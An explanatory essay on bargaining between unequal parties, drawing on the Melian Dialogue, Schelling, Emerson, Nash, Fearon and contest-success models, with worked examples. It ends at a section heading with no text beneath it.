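# The power to impose costs: when unequal parties bargain and when the stronger one simply decides

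## What it means to be able to impose costs

A party has cost-imposing power over another if it can make the other worse off when the two fail to agree. A tenant who can take a landlord to court has a little of this power, and a state with missiles has a lot. It matters most between unequal parties, because a much stronger party that loses nothing when the weaker one refuses has no selfish reason to negotiate and can simply go ahead. "Cost-imposability" is not a settled term for this power, and researchers write variously of the power to hurt, threat points, costs of conflict and leverage.

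One of the oldest arguments on the subject took place on Melos, a small Aegean island that Spartans had colonised. The Melians had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until the Athenians plundered their land, and had then turned openly hostile. In the summer of 416 BC the Athenians and their allies landed more than 3,000 soldiers from 38 ships, and before doing any damage the generals sent envoys to talk. Thucydides, in the *Melian Dialogue*, gives the talks as an exchange of arguments, though nobody knows how closely he kept to the real words. The envoys asked the Melians to leave right and wrong out of it. Among practical people, they said, "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel", and Melos had no such power. (Hobbes and Hume would later make rough equality of power central to their own accounts of justice.)

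Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if Melos became an ally that paid tribute. The Melians wanted to stay neutral, friendly to Athens and allied to neither side. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, so the Melians had to argue that an attack would harm Athens. They said every neutral city would turn hostile, expecting to be attacked next. Sparta would send help out of kinship and concern for its reputation, and if its ships could not get through, its army could march on Athenian territory and on Athens's allies. Athens might also fall one day, and would then want to be remembered as a city that had listened to appeals to fairness. They added that the larger force does not always win a war.

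The envoys had an answer to each of these. They worried about independent islanders and restless subjects, not neutral cities on the mainland. They said the Spartans were too cautious to cross a sea that Athens controlled, and that Athens was willing to accept the risk that its empire would fall. But they thought giving way would hurt Athens. Its subjects believed that any city still independent was one Athens feared to attack, so a friendly, neutral Melos would look to them like proof of Athenian weakness.

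The Melians refused the terms, and the Athenians walled in the city. Melian raiders twice captured part of the siege lines, and the first time they killed some of the guards and brought in grain. But no help came from Sparta, Athenian reinforcements arrived, and someone inside the city turned traitor. In the winter the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 of their own colonists there. Melos did impose costs on Athens, but some dead soldiers and several months of siege were far too little to make Athens accept its neutrality.

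### Taking something and making someone give it up

An army can seize an island or frighten the islanders into handing it over. The economist Thomas Schelling based his account of coercion on this difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He called seizing brute force. Frightening people into compliance draws on what he called the power to hurt, the ability to cause someone pain or loss that they would change their behaviour to avoid.

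Brute force only has to overcome the opponent's strength, whatever the opponent wants. Schelling remarks that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. A threat works only if the victim has something to lose, understands what the other side is asking for, and believes that complying will bring relief. A victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. Unlike force, which has to be used to have an effect, a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

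In Schelling's traffic example, a driver who noses a car into a crowded junction threatens damage, usually to both cars, and hopes that the other driver cares enough about damage and injury to brake. A tank driver does not need anyone to brake. The first driver's threat would not work against a vehicle with nobody in it.

The most important difference for a weaker party is that a stronger opponent can cancel out its strength but cannot cancel the pain it causes in the same way. An army a tenth the size of its enemy may be unable to take or hold anything, yet any harm its side manages to do hurts no less. In Schelling's example, the Jewish population of Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British but could cause enough fear and frustration to affect British decisions. A side that would certainly lose a fight may therefore still have something to bargain with.

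The weaker party may also have no way of hurting the stronger one. Schelling notes that for most of history an army had to win before it could do its worst to the enemy's people, so the losers could not do the same to the victors. The Melians could kill guards on the siege wall but had no means of reaching Athens. In his view, nuclear weapons changed this because a country can now devastate an enemy without first beating its army.

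The stronger side, too, can use the power to hurt, and often finds it easier than fighting. Schelling argues that when nobody doubts how a battle would end, the stronger country can skip it and go straight to threats, as Hitler did with Austria. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling insists that violence still made the Danes submit. The absence of bloodshed is therefore poor evidence that two parties have struck a meaningful bargain.

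### When the stronger side has a reason to bargain

In this section, S is the stronger side, meaning the one that can do more to the other, and W is the weaker side. The example of a blocked delivery bay shows the several ways their dealings can end.

A stranger's van is blocking a baker's loading bay, and a flour delivery is due in ten minutes. No tow truck can come before evening, so she offers the driver a free breakfast to move. He asks for a week of breakfasts, and they settle on two. This is *bargaining*, in which the parties look for terms that both prefer to having no deal, and each has to give something for the other's consent. Suppose instead that a tow truck is waiting at the kerb. The baker points to it, and the driver moves the van without getting anything in return. This is *capitulation*, an agreement in which W accepts what S would otherwise impose. If the driver can't be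 found, the truck tows the van away. This is *imposition*, in which S brings about the outcome it wants without W's consent.

Capitulation can look like bargaining, because it also involves an offer and an acceptance, and both sides may gain. The driver saves himself a trip to the car pound and the baker saves the towing fee. The Athenian envoys said that Melos would gain by submitting before the worst happened, and that Athens would gain by not having to destroy it. But Athens intended to make the island submit either way, so the only open question was how much damage Melos would suffer first.

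Whether the baker pays the driver in breakfasts or pays him nothing depends on what it would cost her to act without his consent. In general, *S bargains out of self-interest only if imposing would cost it more than the concession*. If the driver will move for 30, the baker pays him when a tow costs 80 and calls the truck when it costs 20. Even then, she might pay him out of kindness or because the law obliges her to, but not out of self-interest.

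Weak parties tend to focus on how difficult they can make an attack, as the Melians did, and to forget that the size of what they are asking for matters just as much. The Athenian envoys thought that accepting Melian neutrality would encourage revolt among all their other subjects, so it was a large concession to them, even if it looks small from the outside. A siege of several months could deter them only if it seemed worse than that risk.

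Imposing an outcome can cost S something because W does damage. The driver might sue over a scratched bumper, and the Melians killed Athenian soldiers. Strictly speaking, cost-imposing power is this ability to leave S worse off than if W had stood by.

But standing by can be costly for S too, if S needs something from W, as when the driver has the keys. Schelling says that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, so a person can drag a horse to water but cannot make it drink. The sociologist Richard Emerson based a theory of power on this need in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defines A's dependence on B as rising with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and falling with how easily A can reach those goals another way, counting the cost of doing so. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or P_ab = D_ba.

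Power therefore belongs to a relationship rather than a person. The van driver has some power over a baker who cannot get a tow truck, and he loses most of it when one arrives, although nothing about him has changed. The towing fee measures his remaining power, because the baker must pay it to do without him.

Emerson meant dependence to cover nearly every form of power, including threats. When the parties are very unequal, a narrower definition is more useful, in which S's *dependence* on W is how much S loses if W withholds its cooperation. This is separate from the damage W can do, because one can disappear while the other remains. A disarmed population, for example, cannot harm its conqueror but may still be the only people who know how to work the mines. W's *leverage* is everything that makes S prefer a deal to acting alone, namely S's dependence on W plus the costs W can impose on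 S. If both are near zero, W can rely only on S's goodwill.

### Better off than what?

To say that a deal benefits both sides is to compare it with something, and two different comparisons are available.

Bargaining theorists compare a deal with the *disagreement outcome*, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Many call it the threat point. Esteban and Sakovics describe it as the result of some presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a war. A deal can also be compared with the *no-contact baseline*, which is what each side would have had if the two had never met.

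When strangers trade, the disagreement outcome and the no-contact baseline are usually the same. If a shopper and a greengrocer cannot agree on the price of apples, each keeps what they had before. A threat makes the two differ. Suppose a café owner earns 100 a week. Two men tell her that windows in this street tend to get broken, which would cost her 40, and that for 30 a week they will make sure hers do not. She would end up with 60 if she refused and 70 if she paid, so she pays. The men also prefer the deal, because breaking the windows would bring them nothing except some effort and risk. The deal is peaceful and, in a thin sense, voluntary. It leaves her 10 better off than the disagreement outcome, but 30 worse off than the no-contact baseline, in which the men never came in and she kept all 100.

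Robert Nozick (1974) argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that someone who pays not to be harmed is no better off than if the other person had left them alone, whereas someone who buys a real service is better off than if the seller did not exist. He therefore calls a protection racket unproductive, unlike a genuine protective service. Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, considers a blackmailer who wants $10,000 to keep an embarrassing secret. The victim may well prefer paying to exposure, but without the blackmailer he would have kept both his money and his reputation.

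The baseline needs careful definition. If these two men had never come to the café, a greedier gang might have, so the owner is arguably better off with them. Nozick noticed this problem but didn't think it worth the effort to fix. Wysocki's remedy is to remove only the one party and hold everything else fixed. Falling below the baseline also doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. Your neighbour may sincerely want to put up a hideous building on his own land, which he has every right to do. If you pay him to drop the plan, you are worse off than if he had never existed. Nozick still counts this as a productive exchange, because the neighbour gives up something he wanted for its own sake. Wysocki goes further and argues that whether an exchange is productive has no moral weight at all. The baseline is still useful as a measurement, whatever its moral significance, because it captures a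 loss that the other comparison leaves out.

Much of the quarrel on Melos was over what to compare tribute with, and each side was right about its own comparison. The Athenian envoys, who spoke of preserving Melos for the good of both cities, compared tribute with destruction. The Melians, who asked how it could be as good for them to serve as for Athens to rule, compared it with the independence they said they had enjoyed for seven hundred years.

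The parties can partly choose the disagreement outcome, which also favours whoever can do the most harm. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases in which threats play a role. If the men in the café threaten to burn the place down instead of breaking the windows, and the owner believes them, she will pay a good deal more than 30 and still be better off than if she refused. The threat moves the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to disagreement, in the men's favour without their offering her anything. A weaker party can do the same if it has the means. A kidnapper is usually far weaker than the family or government he deals with, but the ransom leaves them worse off than they were before the kidnapping.

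## The best deal the weaker side can get

If S would lose something by acting alone, W can ask for a concession, but only up to a point. The standard way to find that point comes from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist explanations for war*. Wars kill people and destroy property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would lead to. Fearon argued that explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides did not reach a deal they both preferred to fighting, and not just that each expected to gain from the war, as many scholars had thought. He showed that such a deal always exists under fairly mild assumptions. The same calculation gives the most that W can hope for.

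### Dividing a valley

Suppose S and W both claim a valley with 100 farms. Treat the whole valley as a prize of size 1, so a share of 0.3 means 30 farms. If they fight, the winner takes everything. S wins with probability p, and W with probability 1 − p. Fighting also costs S an amount c_S and W an amount c_W, whoever wins. Both costs are measured as shares of the prize, so c_S = 0.1 means a war would hurt S as much as losing ten farms.

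S gets the valley with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and pays its costs either way. On average, fighting is therefore worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_S = p − c_S

to S. By the same reasoning it is worth 1 − p − c_W to W.

S will accept any share of at least p − c_S, because anything smaller would be worse than fighting. W can have whatever is left, so the most it can get is

1 − (p − c_S) = (1 − p) + c_S.

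The least W will accept is what it expects from fighting, 1 − p − c_W. The most W can get is higher than this by c_S + c_W, the total cost of the war. This gap is the bargaining range, and it contains some deals as long as war has any cost. The gain for the two sides to share is the damage they avoid by not fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 to fighting.

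W's maximum is the sum of 1 − p, its chance of winning, and c_S, what the fight would cost S even if S won. The first term reflects W's strength, and the second reflects what Schelling called the power to hurt. W's own cost of fighting lowers the least it would settle for but does not raise the most it can get.

The three cases below run from a moderate advantage to complete dominance.

| S's chance of winning (p) | S's cost (c_S) | W's cost (c_W) | Least W would accept | Most W can get |
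|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

With the odds at 70 to 30, W gets between 20 and 40 farms, depending on how the two sides negotiate. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, considers what happens when one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side offers the other just enough to stop it fighting and keeps all the savings from peace for itself. If S makes the offer, W gets 20 farms. W gets 40, the most it can get, only if it makes the offer itself.

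In the second case, W has one chance in twenty of winning, and a war would cost it the equivalent of 30 farms. The formula puts the least it would accept at −0.25, so W would rather give up the entire valley and pay S the value of 25 more farms than fight. (The table shows zero because a share of the valley can't be negative.) Weak states have made payments like this. In an example from Baliga and Sjöström, Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by giving up Sardinia and paying 1,200 talents.

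A weak party also has a much better chance of keeping something its opponent only mildly wants. Fearon points out that c_S and c_W measure costs relative to the value of what the winner would gain, so they can be large even in a war that would do little damage, if neither side wants the prize very much. Suppose W can hold a mountain pass long enough to cost S the equivalent of two farms. That gets W at most an extra 2% of a valley with 100 farms, but up to an extra 20% of a hamlet with ten.

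Already holding the land helps the weaker side less than one might expect. Slantchev (2014) adds an existing border to the model in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. At most one side can be unhappy enough with the border to fight over it, because what the two sides could expect from a war adds up to less than the whole valley. The other side would rather give way than fight. If W holds 50 farms and S's position improves to that of the second row, S could expect 93 farms' worth from a war, so W must hand over at least 43 of its 50 farms to keep the peace.

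### When the stronger side is sure to win

If S is certain to win, p is 1 and W's maximum falls to c_S. If a war would cost S the equivalent of five farms, W can keep up to five, even though it has no chance of winning.

Slantchev draws the same conclusion and credits an early version of the idea to Paul Kecskemeti, whose 1958 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined how a losing side can still extract concessions. Senator Stuart Symington apparently took its title, *Strategic Surrender*, to mean that RAND was promoting defeatism, and Congress banned the use of public money to study defeat or surrender of any kind.

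In the last row of the table, c_S is zero as well. S can take the whole valley at no cost, so it has no reason to accept less. W would only lose by fighting, so it hands the valley over. The bargaining range is now a single point, at which S gets everything. Fearon assumes that both costs are above zero, so this is the limit that his model approaches as S's cost falls to zero.

The model still predicts peace here, but on terms that amount to capitulation by W. Fearon's result guarantees only a settlement that both sides prefer to war, and W would prefer almost any settlement to war against an overwhelming opponent.

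Bargaining may well stop before c_S reaches zero, because negotiations take time and attention, which the model leaves out. If S would lose a tenth of a farm by imposing its will and half a farm by spending a week in talks, it has no selfish reason to open talks. It can announce its terms and wait for W to accept them.

### When the weaker side cannot live on its share

So far W has always preferred a small share to a war it would probably lose, but that changes if W needs some minimum to survive. Suppose its people need 15 farms to feed themselves, and S has the 95% chance of winning and the low costs of the second case. S would leave them seven farms at most, so they would starve if they accepted. Fighting gives them a one in twenty chance of getting the whole valley. W therefore fights, because the costs of fighting matter little to people who would otherwise starve.

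In general, no acceptable deal exists when W's minimum is larger than (1 − p) + c_S, the most S will concede. That maximum falls as S gets stronger, so a big enough gap in strength will push it below any fixed minimum.

This is consistent with Fearon's proof, because W now breaks one of his assumptions. Fearon assumes that neither side likes risk, so each would take a sure half of the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. He compares a leader who prefers such gambles to a compulsive gambler and doubts there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. W can prefer a gamble without enjoying risk, because seven farms are worth no more to it than none, so it has nothing to lose by taking a long shot. The same people might be extremely cautious if they had 20 farms.

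In principle, a lottery could leave both sides better off than war. Suppose they agree to draw lots, with a 40% chance that W keeps 15 farms and a 60% chance that it gets nothing. S would keep 94 farms on average, slightly better than the 93 it expects from war, and W's chance of survival would rise from 5% to 40%. Fearon notes that Mafia families have actually used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

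Whichever side loses the draw has a reason to ignore the result. If W loses, it faces starvation again and might as well fight. If W wins, S has 85 farms and could expect 93 from a war. Baliga and Sjöström cite Robert Powell, another theorist of war, for the general point that two sides may be unable to bind themselves to the result of a coin toss.

### Threats when money can change hands

In Fearon's model, war is the only alternative to a deal, and a range of settlements is possible. In Nash's 1953 game, each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the result is a single settlement.

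The game has two stages. Each side begins by declaring a threat, which it will carry out if there is no agreement. Together the threats determine the disagreement payoffs, which we can call d_S and d_W. The two sides then cooperate to earn the largest total they can, T, and split the gain over their disagreement payoffs. If they can pay each other money, they split that gain equally, so W gets

d_W + ½(T − d_S − d_W) = ½T − ½(d_S − d_W).

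S gets ½T + ½(d_S − d_W), which is half the total plus half the difference between the disagreement payoffs. W gets half the total minus half that difference. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) sets out this version of the game and extends it to any number of players.

A formal argument supports the equal split, beyond the feeling that halves are fair. Nash had already argued in 1950 that a reasonable solution should meet four conditions, which *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists. The solution should not depend on the scale used to measure each side's satisfaction. It should leave no possible gain unused. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway should not change it. If the two sides are in identical positions, it should treat them identically. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is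 to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which economists call the *Nash bargaining solution*. When the parties can freely transfer money and care only about the amount, the product is largest when their gains are equal.

A mining company, S, wants to drive its ore through a village, W. It earns 100 if the village agrees. Without a deal, its lorries have to take a long detour, so the company earns 60 and the village earns nothing. These are their disagreement payoffs. The village's road is therefore worth an extra 40 to the company, and the two split that equally, leaving the village with 20 and the company with 80. At this stage the village has no means of doing damage, so its 20 comes entirely from the company's dependence on its road.

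Now suppose the villagers can also block the detour, which would cut the company's payoff by 40 and leave the village's unchanged. The disagreement payoffs become 20 for the company and 0 for the village, so the village gets 50 − 10 = 40, double its previous income, without having to carry out the blockade.

But perhaps the villagers use the detour to take their crops to market, and a blockade would cost them 40 as well. The disagreement payoffs are then 20 and −40. The difference between them is still 60, so the village gets 20, the same as without the threat. In general, a threat earns W half the amount by which the damage to S exceeds the damage to W. A blockade that cost the villagers 10 would earn them an extra 15, and one that cost them more than it cost the company would leave them worse off than making no threat.

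S can also threaten to impose costs. Suppose the company can cut off the village's water, at a cost of 60 to the village and 10 to itself. The disagreement payoffs without a blockade are then 50 and −60, and the village gets 50 − 55 = −5. The company uses the village's road, and the village pays the company. Like the café owner, the village is worse off than if the two had never met. Even with its free blockade, it would get only 15.

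Applied to the valley, Nash's rule picks the middle of Fearon's range, provided that war is the only threat and that both sides can pay in money as well as farms. W's share is

(1 − p) + ½(c_S − c_W).

In the first case that comes to 30 farms, the same as W's chance of winning. In the second it comes to −9, so W gives up the valley and also pays the value of nine farms, or just gives up the valley if it has nothing to pay with. The most W could get in the second case is still seven farms. W's suffering doesn't change that maximum, but it makes the likely settlement far lower, because it counts against W at the same rate as S's suffering counts in W's favour.

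By this logic, people who contribute nothing to a project can gain a lot from it if they can block it at little loss to themselves. An earlier version of the same work, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), considers an official whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. Under a many-player version of Nash's rule, the official's position is worth a quarter of everything the others produce. If the official faced an expected punishment equal to half the lost output for refusing permission without good reason, the position would be worth only about 6%.

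All of this assumes that threats are binding. In Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash, describes Nash's cooperative games as ones in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. An example from Kohlberg and Neyman shows how much this matters. Two players can earn 6 between them, and one of them can wreck the enterprise. With binding threats, that player gets 3. Without binding threats or side payments, it gets 1, because it would lose that 1 by wrecking the enterprise and the other player knows it.

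The villagers whose crops travel by the detour would be in a similar position. Once talks had failed, they would have good reason to leave the road open. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that threats are much easier to enforce when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly.

### When a norm makes grabbing costly

In the valley, acting alone is costly for S because W fights back. Other people, or S's own conscience, can also impose a cost. In *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, Tatur models agents who can impose an outcome but incur a cost if it violates a social norm. He asks which division of the proceeds a society can uphold at the lowest cost.

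His opening example has two partners making something that will sell for $1. Before it is finished, either can steal it and sell it for 60 cents. Each expects the other to steal it and tries to do so first, so the product is never finished. A norm that sets each partner's share and penalises stealing can prevent this. A partner who is due 50 cents would gain 10 by stealing, so a penalty of 10 cents is enough. If the norm promised one partner 70 cents and the other 30, the second would gain 30 by stealing, so the penalty would have to be 30 cents. Heavier penalties are presumably harder for a society to enforce, which makes the equal split the easiest to uphold.

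That result depends on the kind of penalty. Tatur shows that different ways of punishing a grab lead to different well-known solutions:

- With a flat penalty, as in the example, the cheapest norm is an equal split of the money.
- Suppose instead that any attempt to grab more carries the same risk of ending the partnership and leaving the grabber with nothing. Anyone who is going to take that risk may as well try to take everything. What matters is then how each partner's share compares with having it all, and the cheapest norm is the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both partners the same fraction of the satisfaction they would get from the whole dollar.
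- If the risk starts at zero and rises faster and faster with the size of the grab, the main temptation is to take just a little extra. The cheapest norm is then the Nash bargaining solution.

These forms of punishment all give an equal split when both partners feel the same way about risk, but a more cautious partner can get less. Suppose S cares only about the average amount it gets, while W's satisfaction is the square root of its share, which makes a certain 25 cents as good to W as an even chance of the whole dollar. W still gets 50 cents under the flat penalty, but only about 38 under the fixed risk and about 33 under the rising risk. A poor partner with little to fall back on has good reason to be the more cautious one, so the form of punishment may matter a lot to it.

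Tatur also considers partners who are not equally good at stealing. If W has to spend 5 cents to steal the product, stealing is worth 60 cents to S and 55 to W, and the cheapest norm gives S 52.5 cents and W 47.5. As in Nash's game, each gets half of the total, plus or minus half the difference between what each could get alone. The odds of success also matter. Under the rising risk, if W's attempts fail three times as often as S's and neither partner minds risk, S gets 75 cents and W gets 25.

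Taken further, the example leads to the same conclusion as Fearon's. Suppose S could finish and sell the product alone for the full dollar, and W could steal nothing. Under the norm, leaving W 30 cents would then require a 30-cent penalty on S, and the only division that needed no enforcement would give W nothing.

A society might still accept the burden of a more generous norm, and many do protect people who could not protect themselves. Tatur leaves open whether and when norms form. This is the important question for a very weak W, because a norm restrains S only if S has internalized it or someone else can punish S for breaking it.

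### What the models take for granted

Fearon, Nash and Tatur all assume that both sides know the payoffs. If the sides disagree about the odds, they can miss a deal that exists. Say S believes it has a 95% chance of winning all 100 farms at a cost of two farms, so it insists on 93. W believes that S's chance is only 60% and that a war would cost W ten farms, so it insists on 30. Together they demand 123 farms, so no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational sides should still realise there is one true probability, and therefore some deal that both would prefer to fighting, but they can know this without knowing which deal it is.

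Uncertainty about costs is less of an obstacle to peace than uncertainty about strength. When the two sides agree on the odds and are unsure only about each other's costs, Baliga and Sjöström explain, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to the odds, which each side prefers to war whatever its costs are. But when each side has private knowledge of its own strength, no way of bargaining can guarantee peace, because weak parties would always gain by pretending to be strong. A party that can hope only to make victory costly faces another difficulty, because the most it can get depends on c_S, which S knows best and has every reason to understate.

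The models also assume that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Fearon thinks this is usually close enough to the truth, since most disputes involve several issues and the parties can add money to balance a deal. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody seems to have suggested that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. Baliga and Sjöström mention Ron Hassner's work on sacred places, where neither side will accept less than complete control.

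A prize that cannot be split is especially bad for a party whose share would have been small. A party entitled to 40% might reasonably ask to have the prize two years in every five, but one entitled to 7% will probably lose it to the other side and have to hope for compensation. For example, a city cannot be partly neutral, but an empire that wanted to avoid a siege could charge it slightly less tribute.

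Finally, Fearon's calculation and Nash's game assume that the parties keep their deals. In Tatur's model, the partners can break their deals and are deterred only if the penalty is large enough, so somebody or something has to impose it. If S leaves W seven farms this year because taking them would be too much trouble, it might take them next year if that becomes easier.

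## How a gap in strength changes the odds and the costs

The most W can get in a deal is its chance of winning plus S's cost of fighting. A wider gap in strength usually lowers both, but how far depends on the kind of fight and who bears its costs.

### From resources to odds

Economists use a *contest success function* to turn what each side puts into a fight into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the idea to battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. The usual formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If S commits resources R_S and W commits R_W, S wins with probability

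p = R_S^m / (R_S^m + R_W^m).

The exponent m, called the *decisiveness* of the contest, measures how much an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. In a raffle m is 1, so someone with ten tickets against an opponent's one has a ten in eleven chance of winning. The exponent is lower in fights where luck or terrain reduces the effect of the advantage, and higher in fights where the side with a modest advantage nearly always wins.

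The odds that S wins are the ratio of its resources to W's, raised to the power m. Suppose S has ten times as much as W. If m is 1, the odds are 10 to 1 and p is 0.91. If m is 0.5, they are only about 3.2 to 1 and p is 0.76. If m is 2, they are 100 to 1 and p is 0.99. In the valley of 100 farms, if a war would cost S the equivalent of five farms, W could get at most 14 farms if m is 1, 29 if m is 0.5 and 6 if m is 2.

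The table gives W's chance of winning for other gaps.

| S's advantage | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

When the decisiveness parameter m is low, a party with a thousandth of its opponent's resources still has enough chance of winning to justify committing some of them. When m is 2, its chance is one in a million. Hirshleifer points out that in Lanchester's equations of combat the larger force always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m.

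Decisiveness, m, also determines whether a weak party gains much by arming a little. When m is 1 or less, the first rifle W buys improves its chances more than any later one. When m is 2, the first few rifles do almost nothing, but each one helps more than the one before until W has about 58% as many as S.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical justifications for contest functions into four types, each of which can be used to derive the family that includes Tullock's formula. This is a good reason to use the formula, but anyone applying it to a particular fight still has to find the exponent m.

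### Counting the difference instead

Tullock's formula treats ten soldiers against one exactly like 1,000 against 100. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R_S − R_W))),

where k plays the part of m. If k is 0.04, ten soldiers against one win 59% of the time, 100 against ten win 97% of the time, and 1,000 against 100 are practically certain to win. Under this formula, W's chances worsen as both sides grow, even if the ratio between them never changes.

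The choice of formula matters most for a party that doesn't fight. It loses everything under the ratio formula, however little its opponent commits, but keeps something under the difference formula. Hirshleifer considers the latter result realistic because even a conqueror who meets no resistance has to find the spoils and carry them off.

He gives an example in which two sides fight equally well, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. With k at 0.04, the side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort and the other commits none, because any effort would outweigh the gain. The side that submits still gets about 7% of the prize without any negotiation, because taking more would require more effort from the victor than it was worth.

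One-sided submission of this kind can't be stable under the ratio formula. If W committed nothing, S could win with a single soldier, and W would then do better to send a few of its own. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits a close to ideal battle, where the field is featureless, both sides are fully informed, and weapons stay equally effective throughout. The difference formula suits wars where there are places to hide, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. Much of what a very weak party keeps may therefore come from being hard to find.

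### Why the poorer side fights harder

Both formulas use the resources that each side commits to the fight, which may be far less than it owns. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders have good reason to invest relatively more in fighting, and so often improve their position relative to richer ones.

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* describe a simple case in which two countries compete for something neither yet owns, such as an offshore oilfield. They fight equally well, m is 1, and each chooses how much to spend. If the field is worth 100, each does best by spending 25, and each has an even chance of winning. A country with 1,000 spends no more than a country with 30, because outspending its rival ten times over would mean paying 250 for a prize worth 100.

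The equality ends when the poorer country can't afford 25, a quarter of the value of the prize. It then spends all it has, and the richer country can spend less too. The figures below come from the formulas in the notes and hold if the richer country can always afford what it wants to spend.

| What W owns | W spends | S spends | S's chance of winning | Most S would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
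| 25 or more | 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 19 |

The last column is the value of the prize minus what S could expect from fighting. It falls as W gets poorer because S becomes more likely to win and needs to spend less to do so.

According to the lecture notes, the even result depends heavily on the assumption that a poor country can buy fighting power at the same price as a rich one. In reality, wealth often buys better weapons and training as well as more of them.

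High decisiveness can also prevent the paradox. Suppose two clans have 80 and 20 workers. Each clan divides its workers between farming, where each grows one sack of grain, and fighting over the combined harvest. If m is 1, the small clan does best by sending all 20 to fight, and the large clan sends about 25. The other 55 workers grow 55 sacks, of which the large clan gets about 31 and the small clan about 25. Without fighting, the large clan would have had 80 sacks and the small one 20.

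If m is 4, the small clan still sends everyone, but the large clan now sends 31 workers and takes about 42 of the 49 sacks. The small clan, which began with 20% of the workers, gets fewer than eight sacks, or about 15% of the grain, compared with 45% at the lower decisiveness. In this example the paradox disappears once m is a little above 3.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 people. In each round, paired players divided their resources between producing income and fighting over it. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new, randomly chosen partner each round. The main competing predictions were that players would cooperate to maximize the group's income, or that they would settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

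The results overwhelmingly matched the Nash equilibrium, though players cooperated somewhat more than it predicts. Players with fixed partners cooperated more, and so did players who had reached the sixteenth round, which suggests that some pairs slowly learned to fight less. The experiments also supported the paradox of power. They are better evidence about incentives than about war, since the players faced small stakes and knew the rules exactly.

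Other experiments come closer to bargaining. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) gave players unequal resources to divide between production and preparing for a winner-take-all fight. Most prepared too much for the fight, yet many then compromised, even when they could have expected more from fighting. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues let defeated players destroy their own resources before the winner could collect them. They found that this option, which left losers with some power, could reduce the effort that players put into taking.

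### The same damage at a lower cost

The stronger party's cost of fighting (c_S) is measured as a share of the prize, so it falls when the prize becomes more valuable, even if the weaker party remains just as dangerous.

Suppose W lives on a hillside that S could use only as pasture, worth 20, and W can do 25 worth of damage to S. S would lose by taking the hillside even if it were certain to win, so W can keep all of it. Then someone finds silver there, and the hillside is now worth 500. W can still do only 25 of damage, which protects at most 5% of the hillside's value. If S is sure to win, W can hold out for up to 25 in exchange for leaving, which is close to the 20 it could protect before, but it can no longer keep its home.

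How much S has also matters. If S has 12 wagons of grain and needs ten to get through the winter, losing five would be a catastrophe, and it would give up a lot to avoid the risk. If S has 1,000 wagons, it can lose five and still have plenty. Growth therefore makes S bolder by removing the danger of ruin. After that, further growth has less effect on its boldness, because the prize, like the loss, matters less to a side that already has plenty.

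Distance helps W because an army far from home has to use part of its strength to move and feed itself. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient. If S has ten times W's resources but can bring only a quarter of them to the battlefield, its real advantage is 2.5 to 1, and with m at 1 its chance of winning falls from 91% to 71%. Better transport can restore the advantage without adding soldiers. But distance also protects S's cities from W, as it protected Athens from the Melians.

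### Strong states that lose

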